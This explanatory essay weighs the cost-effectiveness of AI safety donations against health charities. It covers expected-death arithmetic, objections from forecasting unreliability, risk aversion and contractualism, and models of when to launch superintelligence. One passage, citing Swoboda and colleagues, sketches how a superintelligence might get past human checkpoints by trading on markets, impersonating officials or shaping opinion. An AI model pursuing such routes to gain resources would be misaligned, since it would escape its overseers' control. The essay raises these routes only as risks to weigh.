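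One of those readers quoted the default settings for a small AI safety project in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities. The defaults are a 96.4% chance that the project has no effect and, if it does have one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are the same size, the net benefit is 40% (70% minus 30%) of what it would be if every effect were good. If Lifland's $375 left out the possibility of harm, allowing for it would raise the cost to about $940, still much less than $4,500. The cost would reach $4,500 if the chance of a good effect fell to about 54%. On these assumptions, AI safety work would still cost less per life saved than the health charities despite a substantial chance of harm, unless harm were almost as likely as benefit.

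For people alive today, the student's estimate is more favourable to AI safety than it first appears. The student estimates that a new safety researcher does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities, but this counts 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8.2 billion alive today reduces the equivalent to about $465,000 a year, close to what it may cost to employ the researcher. However, the calculation uses a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which the student wrongly attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate was 25%. Replacing 0.75% with 5% raises the $465,000 to about $3.1 million. The student drafted the post with the help of an AI system and has since warned that other numbers in it are probably wrong too.

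The student also made an adjustment that Lewis and Lifland left out. If advanced AI arrives soon and goes well, it might quickly end malaria and poverty, so children a donor saves today might have survived anyway. If it goes badly, those children might die a few years later. In the student's model, the adjustment raises health charities' cost per life saved from $4,000 to $5,400.

More careful analyses may exist in private. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests that so few are public because grantmakers share their views by word of mouth, few people are good at this kind of analysis, publishing criticism is uncomfortable in a small field, and large funders can show their work to their own donors without exposing it to public criticism. In April 2026, a commenter from the funding platform Manifund said the platform had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of people who make YouTube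 videos about AI safety, and had no others planned.

### How much weight future people need

For a donor who gives future people some weight, preventing extinction saves more than the people now alive. Let w be the value of all the future lives that depend on humanity's survival, as a multiple of the value of everyone alive today. The cost per life then becomes:

adjusted cost = cost per living person saved ÷ (1 + w)

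Because the estimates are so rough, suppose AI safety ranks clearly first only if it saves a life for $450 or less, a tenth of the cost at the best health charities. Lifland's estimate meets that standard even if future people are given no weight (w = 0). Thornley's $9,000 meets it only if future people count for at least 19 times as much as the present generation, and Lewis's figure only if they count for more than 200 times as much.

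Todd's answer was at least 10 to 100 times. He thought that, because of diminishing returns, someone who cares only about the present could easily prefer bed nets. But he thought ordinary concern for future generations could be enough to put existential risk first, even for someone who doesn't believe the far future matters more than anything else.

A multiple of ten is possible without an enormous future. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives an expected 165 billion future people. Halving that number, because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, leaves about ten times as many people as are alive today. A donor who values each future person a tenth as much as a living one would set w at about one, which halves the cost per life and roughly closes the gap between Thornley's estimate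 and bed nets.

### When saving one life also changes the future

The formula treats a life saved by a bed net as having no effect on later generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question that assumption. They accept for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as present ones, but they find that extinction isn't the only disaster with permanent effects in standard models of population. They compare disasters using:

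long-term value ratio = share of present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

The ratio is 1 for extinction, since both shares are 100%. If the population always recovers from smaller disasters, the ratios for those disasters are below 1, and preventing extinction does the most for the future. Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and income, so people have more children until the population returns to its old level. If social norms determine family size instead, a disaster that kills half the population leaves it indefinitely at half the size it would otherwise have been. The ratio is then 1 for disasters of every size.

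In the third model, developed by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents can afford more children but lose more pay when they take time away from work. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the second effect outweighs the first after a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people, so the population eventually falls by a larger share than the disaster killed. The ratio of the eventual loss to the initial loss is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on these exact figures.

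If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages don't change, so survivors have no economic reason to have more or fewer children. In the Barro-Becker model, a nuclear war that killed half of humanity and destroyed half its factories, buildings and machines would permanently halve the population, with a ratio of exactly 1.

By the same reasoning, a donor could help the future without preventing any disaster. The donor could save a life with bed nets for $5,000 and add $40,000 of capital, the world average per person, so that the extra person doesn't leave everyone else with less. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that if 10²⁴ people will live in the future, each $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion future lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on preventing pandemics adds only 200 million.

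That comparison depends on a very pessimistic estimate of what pandemic spending achieves, which implies a cost of about $60 million per living person saved, compared with $45,000 for the nets and capital. At Lifland's $375, preventing an AI catastrophe would be 120 times as cost-effective as the nets and capital. Alexandrie and Eden call their proposal unconventional and perhaps politically impractical, and don't claim that it is among the best ways to help the future.

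Their framework also assumes that policymakers have already divided their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger does the same amount of good for the present generation. Without that assumption, the ratio alone can't determine which danger a longtermist should fund. The assumption fits AI poorly if governments have neglected its risks. Another difficulty is that donors usually can't choose the size of the disaster they prevent. Better pandemic monitoring, for instance, lowers the chance of both mild outbreaks and ones that could kill everyone.

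Even so, how concern for future people affects the donor's choice depends on the population model. If social norms determine family size, saving a child from malaria raises the population permanently, just as saving each person from extinction does. Giving more weight to future people then increases the value of both options equally, so AI safety is still the better choice if it saves a life for $375, against $4,500 for a health charity, and still the worse one if it takes $100,000. The extra weight favours preventing extinction only to the extent that populations recover from smaller losses, as they do in the Malthusian model.

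## Objections to ranking causes by expected deaths

A donor who compares AI safety with bed nets by cost per life saved treats an expected death from AI as equal to a death from malaria. Many people reject this equivalence, regardless of what a donation achieves. Some don't trust the probability used to calculate expected deaths from AI, and others don't accept that a small risk to billions of people can outweigh a large risk to a few.

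### Comparing a count with a guess

When the 23-year-old from the UK published his chance of dying young from AI, readers objected to his putting it beside a life table. The life table comes from counting people who have died, while the AI figure predicts something that has never happened. One reader asked for error bounds. If the 3.7% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, AI's share of the young man's total risk could be anywhere from 6.5% to 87%:

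low end: 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 5.3) = 6.5%

high end: 37 ÷ (37 + 5.3) = 87%

One reader thought a tenfold margin of error was far too small for such a speculative forecast, and said that nobody should call AI their most likely cause of death when the uncertainty is that large.

The young man replied that the life table is a forecast too, since it assumes today's death rates will continue for 30 years. He also argued that a noisy estimate isn't wrong in any known direction, because if he had known 3.7% was too high, he would have lowered it. He wasn't sure what error bounds on a probability would mean, since a probability already expresses doubt about whether something will happen.

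A count of expected deaths uses only the average probability, which wide error bounds can raise. A reader whose error bounds give equal weight to 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% should use their average, 13.7%, which is nearly four times the original estimate of 3.7%.

That reply fails if the estimates are biased in one direction. The young man suspected they were, because most come from people who were already worried. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this suspicion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or their own judgement. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers have records of asteroid impacts. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but these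 reveal little about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Any estimate of the chance of extinction from AI therefore has to rest on judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' chart. Few participants changed their minds over months of debate, even though there were cash prizes for persuading others.

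A good record on other questions doesn't settle which forecasters to believe about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as accurate except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000-fold. Yet if the two forecast different events, showing reliably which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. If they forecast the same events, the number is nearer 100,000 by a rough calculation, which is still far more than anyone makes.

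Several kinds of selection could push the estimates up. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. The choice of which danger to study can also inflate its estimate. Suppose there are 20 speculative dangers, each with a true probability of 1%, and analysts' guesses are often wrong by a factor of up to ten. The danger that attracts the most attention will be one that somebody put near 10%, even though it is no more likely than the others.

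How much selection matters depends on how far the estimate would have to fall to change the ranking. A 10% risk over a century would have to be about 13 times too high for AI to cause fewer expected deaths than malaria, while a 1% risk would have to be only about 1.3 times too high. Selection could easily account for the smaller error, and perhaps for the larger one.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle. Its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, and the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' figure was a rough judgement, but it was much more useful than no figure.

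Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority. They also limit their objection to public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can check. A donor spending their own money on a hunch doesn't have to meet that standard. Unreliable estimates aren't evidence that the risk is low, so someone who discards them still needs another reason to rank AI below malaria.

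### Whether the risk is negligible

Some critics claim to know that the risk is low. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. The four are AI researchers, and one is a Google vice president. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment, and that none of these fits AI. People supply AI with its power, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if the economy had automated everything from mining to chip-making, and people could halt that automation at many points along the way. They could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

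Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, agree that such checkpoints exist but think most come too late. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might get resources nobody meant to give it by earning money on financial markets, impersonating officials or shaping public opinion. The best checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system, but companies or governments in a race may build it anyway.

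Richards and colleagues also compare the case for making extinction a priority with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Similarly, if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it the top priority. This is a fair criticism of some arguments about the far future, but a count of living people cannot exceed 8.2 billion. If the critics are right that the probability is tiny, say one in a million over a century, AI would average 82 expected deaths a year, far fewer than measles causes, and would rank near the bottom.

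Richards and colleagues don't give a probability, but a critic's chance of being wrong matters a great deal. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the risk is practically zero but gives a 5% chance to the view that it is 10%. Their overall probability is 0.5%, which averages 410,000 expected deaths a year over a century, or two thirds of malaria's annual toll. Price similarly argues that the bigger the bang, the lower the bar for taking a danger seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk for a technology that could kill everyone. The comparison is inexact because nobody knows what corresponds to one flight, but experts who dismiss the danger would have to be extraordinarily confident to meet any similar standard.

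Price's rule works best when precautions have few drawbacks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), a fuller statement of the sceptical view, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse. They expect AI to spread through society as earlier technologies did, and they prefer resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand attacks and accidents of every kind. They defended this approach again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), while conceding that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

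Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* describes what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. A median outcome can be harmless even if there is a 10% chance of disaster, just as the median outcome of Russian roulette is survival. Someone could therefore accept this forecast and still count hundreds of millions of expected deaths. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast itself, including the idea that people can safely put aside a class of speculative risks.

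### Whether extinction draws attention from present harms

Richards and colleagues add that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have limited time, so they fear that work on extinction will displace work on surveillance, biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. They are clearly right in one respect, because the purpose of a ranking is to move money from lower causes to higher ones. An expected-death count also omits most of the harms they list. For example, it excludes police use of facial recognition to track protesters if nobody dies as a result.

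Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. In two of the experiments, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

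Reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one study, people who had read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The largest study didn't find the same drop. In every group in that study, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

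These experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, so they can't show how legislatures divide their time or how foundations divide their grants. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the wider question as contested. The evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other present harms and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They find the charge of distraction largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs are real. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

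### A sure rescue and a long shot

Even a person who trusts the probability may not want to multiply it by the number of people at risk. Suppose one programme is certain to save 1,000 people. Another costs the same and has a 1 in 8 million chance of preventing the death of all 8 billion people, but otherwise does nothing. Each saves 1,000 lives in expectation, so the two rank equally by expected deaths. Most people would choose the first, because the second will almost certainly save no one.

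Economists call this risk aversion. A risk-averse person gets less value from each additional unit of something good, so a small chance of a huge amount is worth less to them than its average. One simple way to model this is to take the square root of the number of lives. The answer then depends on whether the number is the lives the donor saves or the people left alive in the world:

| What goes under the square root | Value of the sure rescue | Value of the long shot |
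|---|---|---|
| Lives the donor saves | 31.6 | 0.011 |
| People left alive | 0.0056 | 0.011 |

If value is the square root of the number of lives saved, saving 1,000 people for certain is nearly 3,000 times better than a 1 in 8 million chance of saving all 8 billion, because the square root of 8 billion is only about 89,000. If value is the square root of the number of people left alive, the long shot is twice as good, because saving 1,000 people when 8 billion others are safe barely changes the square root, while extinction reduces it to zero.

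A risk-averse donor who wants to be sure of helping someone has a reason not to fund work on preventing a catastrophe, but one who wants to be sure the world avoids the worst has a reason to fund it. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants reflect the second kind of risk aversion. Under them, an accident that kills 100 people is acceptable only if it is 100 times less likely than one that kills 10, although expected deaths would be equal if it were only ten times less likely. Losing everyone at once may also be worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, because nobody is left to look after the injured, rebuild or remember the dead.

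Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities that Lashkari raised against Jones's budgets, can similarly favour either cause. In the standard experiment, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one whose mixture they don't know, even when they have no reason to think either colour more likely. Suppose a budget could either save 1 million people for certain with bed nets or remove a hundredth of an AI risk that might be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The AI work would save between 82,000 and 8.2 million lives in expectation. A donor who looks at the worst case for their own contribution compares 82,000 with 1 million and buys nets. A planner who worries about the worst case for the world assumes the risk is 10%, in which case the AI work would save about eight times as many people in expectation as the nets.

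That holds only if the planner is confident that the work removes a hundredth of the risk. If the work might remove none of it, bed nets rank higher for the planner too.

### Small probabilities and large risks

Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that, even if the chance that he is honest is tiny, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Almost everyone would refuse, and some philosophers conclude that people are allowed to ignore very small probabilities.

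Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. A 5% risk, for example, is much higher than the risk of fire that households insure against. People can take it seriously without an unusual theory of small probabilities.

A single donor may have only a tiny effect on the probability of catastrophe. At the rate Lifland assumed, $3 billion lowers that probability by 1 in 1,000, so $1 million lowers it by 1 in 3 million and saves about 2,700 lives in expectation. The same $1 million spent on bed nets would almost certainly save about 220 people, so a donor who ignores chances as small as 1 in 3 million would buy the nets.

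But if 3,000 donors with $1 million each reason this way, together they give up a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which few people would call negligible. A rule whose answer reverses when the donors are considered together isn't a good guide to what the group should do.

A single bed net also has only a small chance of preventing a death, about 1 in 1,400 in GiveWell's large Congo grant. But malaria deaths are mostly separate events, so over many nets the chances average out and a large donation will almost certainly save someone. Donations to reduce AI risk all depend on the same event, so their chances don't average out. Pooling them raises the chance of preventing the catastrophe, but even the full $3 billion has a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether it happens.

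### What a donor could say to each person

Contractualists object to adding up harms to different people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if the agent can't justify it to every other person. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and people can't combine their objections. In Scanlon's example, a technician in a television transmitter room is getting very painful electric shocks during the World Cup final. Turning off the transmitter would free him but would interrupt the match for millions of viewers for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks you should turn it off however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's.

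In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Rethink Priorities applies this reasoning to charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The argument starts from the principle illustrated by the transmitter room case, that preventing one grave harm takes priority over preventing any number of comparatively tiny ones.

It then extends the principle from harms to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's, but not both. Helping the 200 prevents two expected deaths, while helping Amy prevents half of one. A contractualist who judges an act by how much it improves each person's prospects should probably still help Amy, because nobody else would gain nearly as much. Such a contractualist can also approve of mass vaccination, which improves everyone's prospects beforehand even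 though it harms a few people.

On this argument, a donor should buy bed nets even if work on existential risk saves more lives in expectation. Bed nets noticeably lower some people's chance of dying, while work on existential risk lowers everyone's chance by a tiny amount, often taken to be about 1 in 10,000. These tiny gains to 8.2 billion people don't add up to one strong claim on the donor. Including future people doesn't change the result, since any particular one of them is very unlikely ever to exist.

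The essay concedes that if the risk from AI to living people is high enough, and money can reduce it enough, AI safety beats bed nets even for a contractualist. It expresses doubt that most people's estimates are that high.

A commenter on the argument tried to estimate when AI safety work would reduce a person's risk of death more than a bed net does. Where the Against Malaria Foundation works, malaria usually kills less than 0.3% of people a year, and a net lasts about two years, so a net lowers an average person's chance of dying by at most 0.6 percentage points. Many people who work on AI put the chance of dying from it in the next few decades well above 0.6%, but a contractualist must compare the reductions in risk. Spending $100,000 clearly can't lower anyone's risk from AI by a whole percentage point, but the commenter thought that many people who worry about AI would expect $100 million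 a year, over several years, to do so. Another participant was more pessimistic and added that safety work might sometimes increase the danger.

GiveWell's Congo grant gives a more realistic figure for nets. If each of its 92 million nets protects two people, each person's chance of dying falls by about 0.036 percentage points on average. At Lifland's rate, the same $276 million spent on AI safety would lower everyone's risk by about 0.009 points, a quarter as much.

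This comparison depends oddly on the size of the budget. Spending more on nets reaches more people but still gives each of them 0.036 points, whereas spending more on AI safety increases the gain for everyone. At Lifland's rate, the average gain from AI safety exceeds the gain from a net once the budget passes about $1.1 billion. A contractualist could therefore favour nets for each of ten separate $200 million grants but AI safety for a single $2 billion grant.

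Averages also don't show which people have the strongest claims to help. Most of those who die of malaria are young children, so a bed net does much more for them than for an adult. The commenter described a more extreme case: someone with a weak immune system who has a 50% chance of dying if infected. In areas with 300 cases per 1,000 people a year, protecting that person could lower their annual risk of death by 15 percentage points, which is more than most estimates of the entire risk from AI.

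Contractualists disagree about whether only the strongest claim counts. Rethink Priorities allows that you might save 1,000 people from a 49% risk of death instead of one person from a 50% risk, because those claims are nearly equal. On Lifland's figures, the average gains from nets and from AI safety are close enough that the number of people who benefit from AI safety, 8.2 billion, might matter. On Lewis's figures, spending $276 million on AI safety lowers each person's risk by less than 1 in 3 million, compared with about 1 in 2,700 for someone under a net. Because the gain from a net is more than 1,000 times as large, a contractualist would buy nets however many people shared the smaller benefit.

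## The case that living people gain from faster AI development

Advanced AI might save lives by speeding up medical research or even ending ageing. Donors who compare AI safety with bed nets usually leave this out and count only the deaths AI might cause. If only people alive today matter, the estimate should include both the deaths AI causes and the deaths it prevents. Delaying AI to reduce the danger would also delay any cures, so concern for people alive today can be a reason to build AI sooner.

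The fullest version of this argument is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher better known for warning about AI and defending future generations. Here he sets future generations aside and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world that never builds it isn't safe either. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death every day and eventually dies of the disease. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make between AI companies and people playing Russian roulette, which suggests that everyone would be fine if the companies stopped.

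### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if:

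(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, developing it raises their life expectancy whenever the risk that it immediately kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to stop, the 1,400 years becomes 60 and the risk must be below one third.

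The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

risk < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good but only 20 years longer, the limit is two thirds.

When the chance that launching kills everyone is exactly 97%, launching gives people the same 40 years on average as not launching, but only because everyone gets about 1,400 years in the 3% of cases where they don't die at once.

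### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, when the technology may be safer. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. If the launch comes after t years, the average number of years people have left is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

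The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The initial risk is p₀, and r is the rate at which it falls. The best launch date is:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the answer is zero or negative, people should launch immediately. Another way to put this is that they should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). That threshold is 69% if the risk falls by 1% of its value each year, 19% if it falls by 10%, and 3.4% if it falls by half. The formula gives these delays:

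| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Delays are short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and also when it improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. They are longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly.

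However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, when the actual number is about 62 million. People alive today are fairly young on average, so most of their deaths are decades away. With today's actual death rate of about 0.76%, the launch threshold for a risk that falls 10% a year is about 6% instead of 19%. An initial risk of 10% would then justify waiting a few years, whereas the table shows no delay.

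### Discounting, diminishing value and the worse off

Some people care less about years in the distant future. If they discount each year by 3%, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for a 40-year life. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, it rises from 9.4 to 11 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

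Discounting can have the opposite effect if superintelligence makes life much better, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. With the same 3% discount rate but life twice as good after the launch, the 11-year delay shrinks to less than 7 years and the 29-year delay disappears.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a typical measure of this reluctance from health economics, which implies that people would risk their remaining life to double it only if the chance of success was at least 60%. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk of death then drops from 97% to 93%, or from 33% to 26% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. In the timing model, this lengthens delays,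 but most remain modest.

Giving priority to the worse off usually favours an earlier launch. Old or ill people may not survive a long delay, and people with hard lives have less to lose. An exception is the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view the best date is much later, because a launch would do little for the old and could cause the young to lose the decades they would normally expect. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

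### Fast development and a late pause

Safety work probably doesn't progress at a constant rate. Before anyone builds the first system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

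He also adds safety tests to the model. A planner can launch a system early if it passes repeatedly, or keep working on it if it fails. This does better than fixing a launch date in advance, but only if the people in charge change their plans in response to the results.

Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong. An early pause might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so that AI advances suddenly when the ban ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He thinks a pause by the leading company is less likely to cause these problems, because it ends when competitors catch up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months,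 so such a pause would be short.

### The lives lost in a year of delay

A simple death count makes the same point without any thousand-year lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, then delaying it by a year costs 62 million lives, which as a share of the people alive today is:

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76%

The delay therefore saves lives overall only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

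This break-even assumes that superintelligence stops every death, that a one-year delay postpones that benefit by a full year, and that every death counts equally. Weaker assumptions lower the break-even. If superintelligence prevents only a quarter of deaths, the break-even is 0.19 points. If it cures diseases without stopping ageing, the people it saves might gain 15 years each, while the victims of a catastrophe would lose about 40, so counting years of life instead of deaths gives 0.28 points. Allowing for a 10% chance that the launch kills everyone lowers the original figure to 0.68 points, because some of the people saved by an earlier launch would die in the catastrophe.

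Under some other assumptions, the delay must reduce the probability of catastrophe by more to break even. If a catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, the required reduction is 1.5 percentage points. It would also rise if the count included other dangers that superintelligence might help to control, such as engineered pandemics.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. If this led to a slowdown of one to two years, at most 62 million to 124 million more people would die, and the slowdown would have to lower the risk by 0.76 to 1.5 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If the risk is 10%, that means removing about 8% to 15% of it, which seems achievable. If the risk is 2%, it means removing 38% to 76%. If the risk is 0.38%, as superforecasters estimated in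 2022, even eliminating it wouldn't make up for a one-year delay.

Such a slowdown would probably do less harm than estimated, because doctors and biologists could keep using the AI that already exists. Its benefit depends on how far away superintelligence is. If it is close, the extra year might fall in the period when Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest. If it is 20 years away, researchers would spend that year on systems that may not resemble the dangerous ones.

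### Growth and extinction in Jones's model

Before he studied safety budgets, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024), he first considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run it for 40 years, which raises their consumption 55-fold but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, which Jones thinks is more reasonable, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't run it in either case.

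A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch. If satisfaction levels off as people get richer, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. But if the AI also halves death rates, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because someone who is already rich gains little from more money but a lot from another century of life.

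Unlike Bostrom, Jones includes future people, though he discounts their welfare. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that people who consider extinction worse would accept less risk. Neither of his models includes safety work, and the first also leaves out growth without AI. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding both to the first model. Ordinary growth of 2% a year makes people less willing to run the AI. A six-month pause for safety work helps in some versions and harms in others, depending on the discount rate and how quickly satisfaction levels off.

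### Whether AI would end ageing, and for whom

The case for hurrying depends mainly on longer lives, and nobody knows whether superintelligence would provide them. Even serious doubt about this has surprisingly little effect on Bostrom's first model. If a successful launch has only a 5% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise live 40 more years, average remaining life expectancy after a success is 108 years. The limit on acceptable risk is then still 63%. With a 1% chance of such long lives, the limit is 25%, or 11% if extra years have diminishing value.

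This model multiplies a small probability by more than a thousand extra years of life for everyone alive. That should worry anyone who adopted a person-affecting view to avoid longtermist arguments, which multiply a small probability by trillions of future people. The death count is less sensitive, because a 1% chance of ending all deaths lowers the expected deaths from a year's delay to 620,000.

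New treatments also need clinical trials and time to reach people. Bostrom gives this as a reason to doubt that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates. The same problem might slow the medical benefits of superintelligence itself, but delaying its launch would still do harm. If treatments arrive ten years after launch, launching a year later means people wait eleven years for them.

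Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he agrees that it would change the best launch date a lot. In his example, people learn that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then do them less harm than waiting 10 years does now. One critic proposed moving the roughly $200 billion a year that the industry spends on AI research into research on ageing, which receives less than $10 billion. Another participant, who was also very worried about AI, doubted this would work, because people aren't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

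Even if the treatments existed, some people might never receive them. If only a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and everyone else got the usual 40, the average would be 176 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk of death up to 77%. But nine people in ten would share that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom discusses how the best launch date differs between old and young or rich and poor, but treats which countries or people would benefit most as outside the paper's scope.

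Several readers raised the possibility that whoever controls superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's main models include no outcome worse than death. Adding one would lower the acceptable risk, and very long lives could make such an outcome worse.

### Consent and concern for humanity's survival

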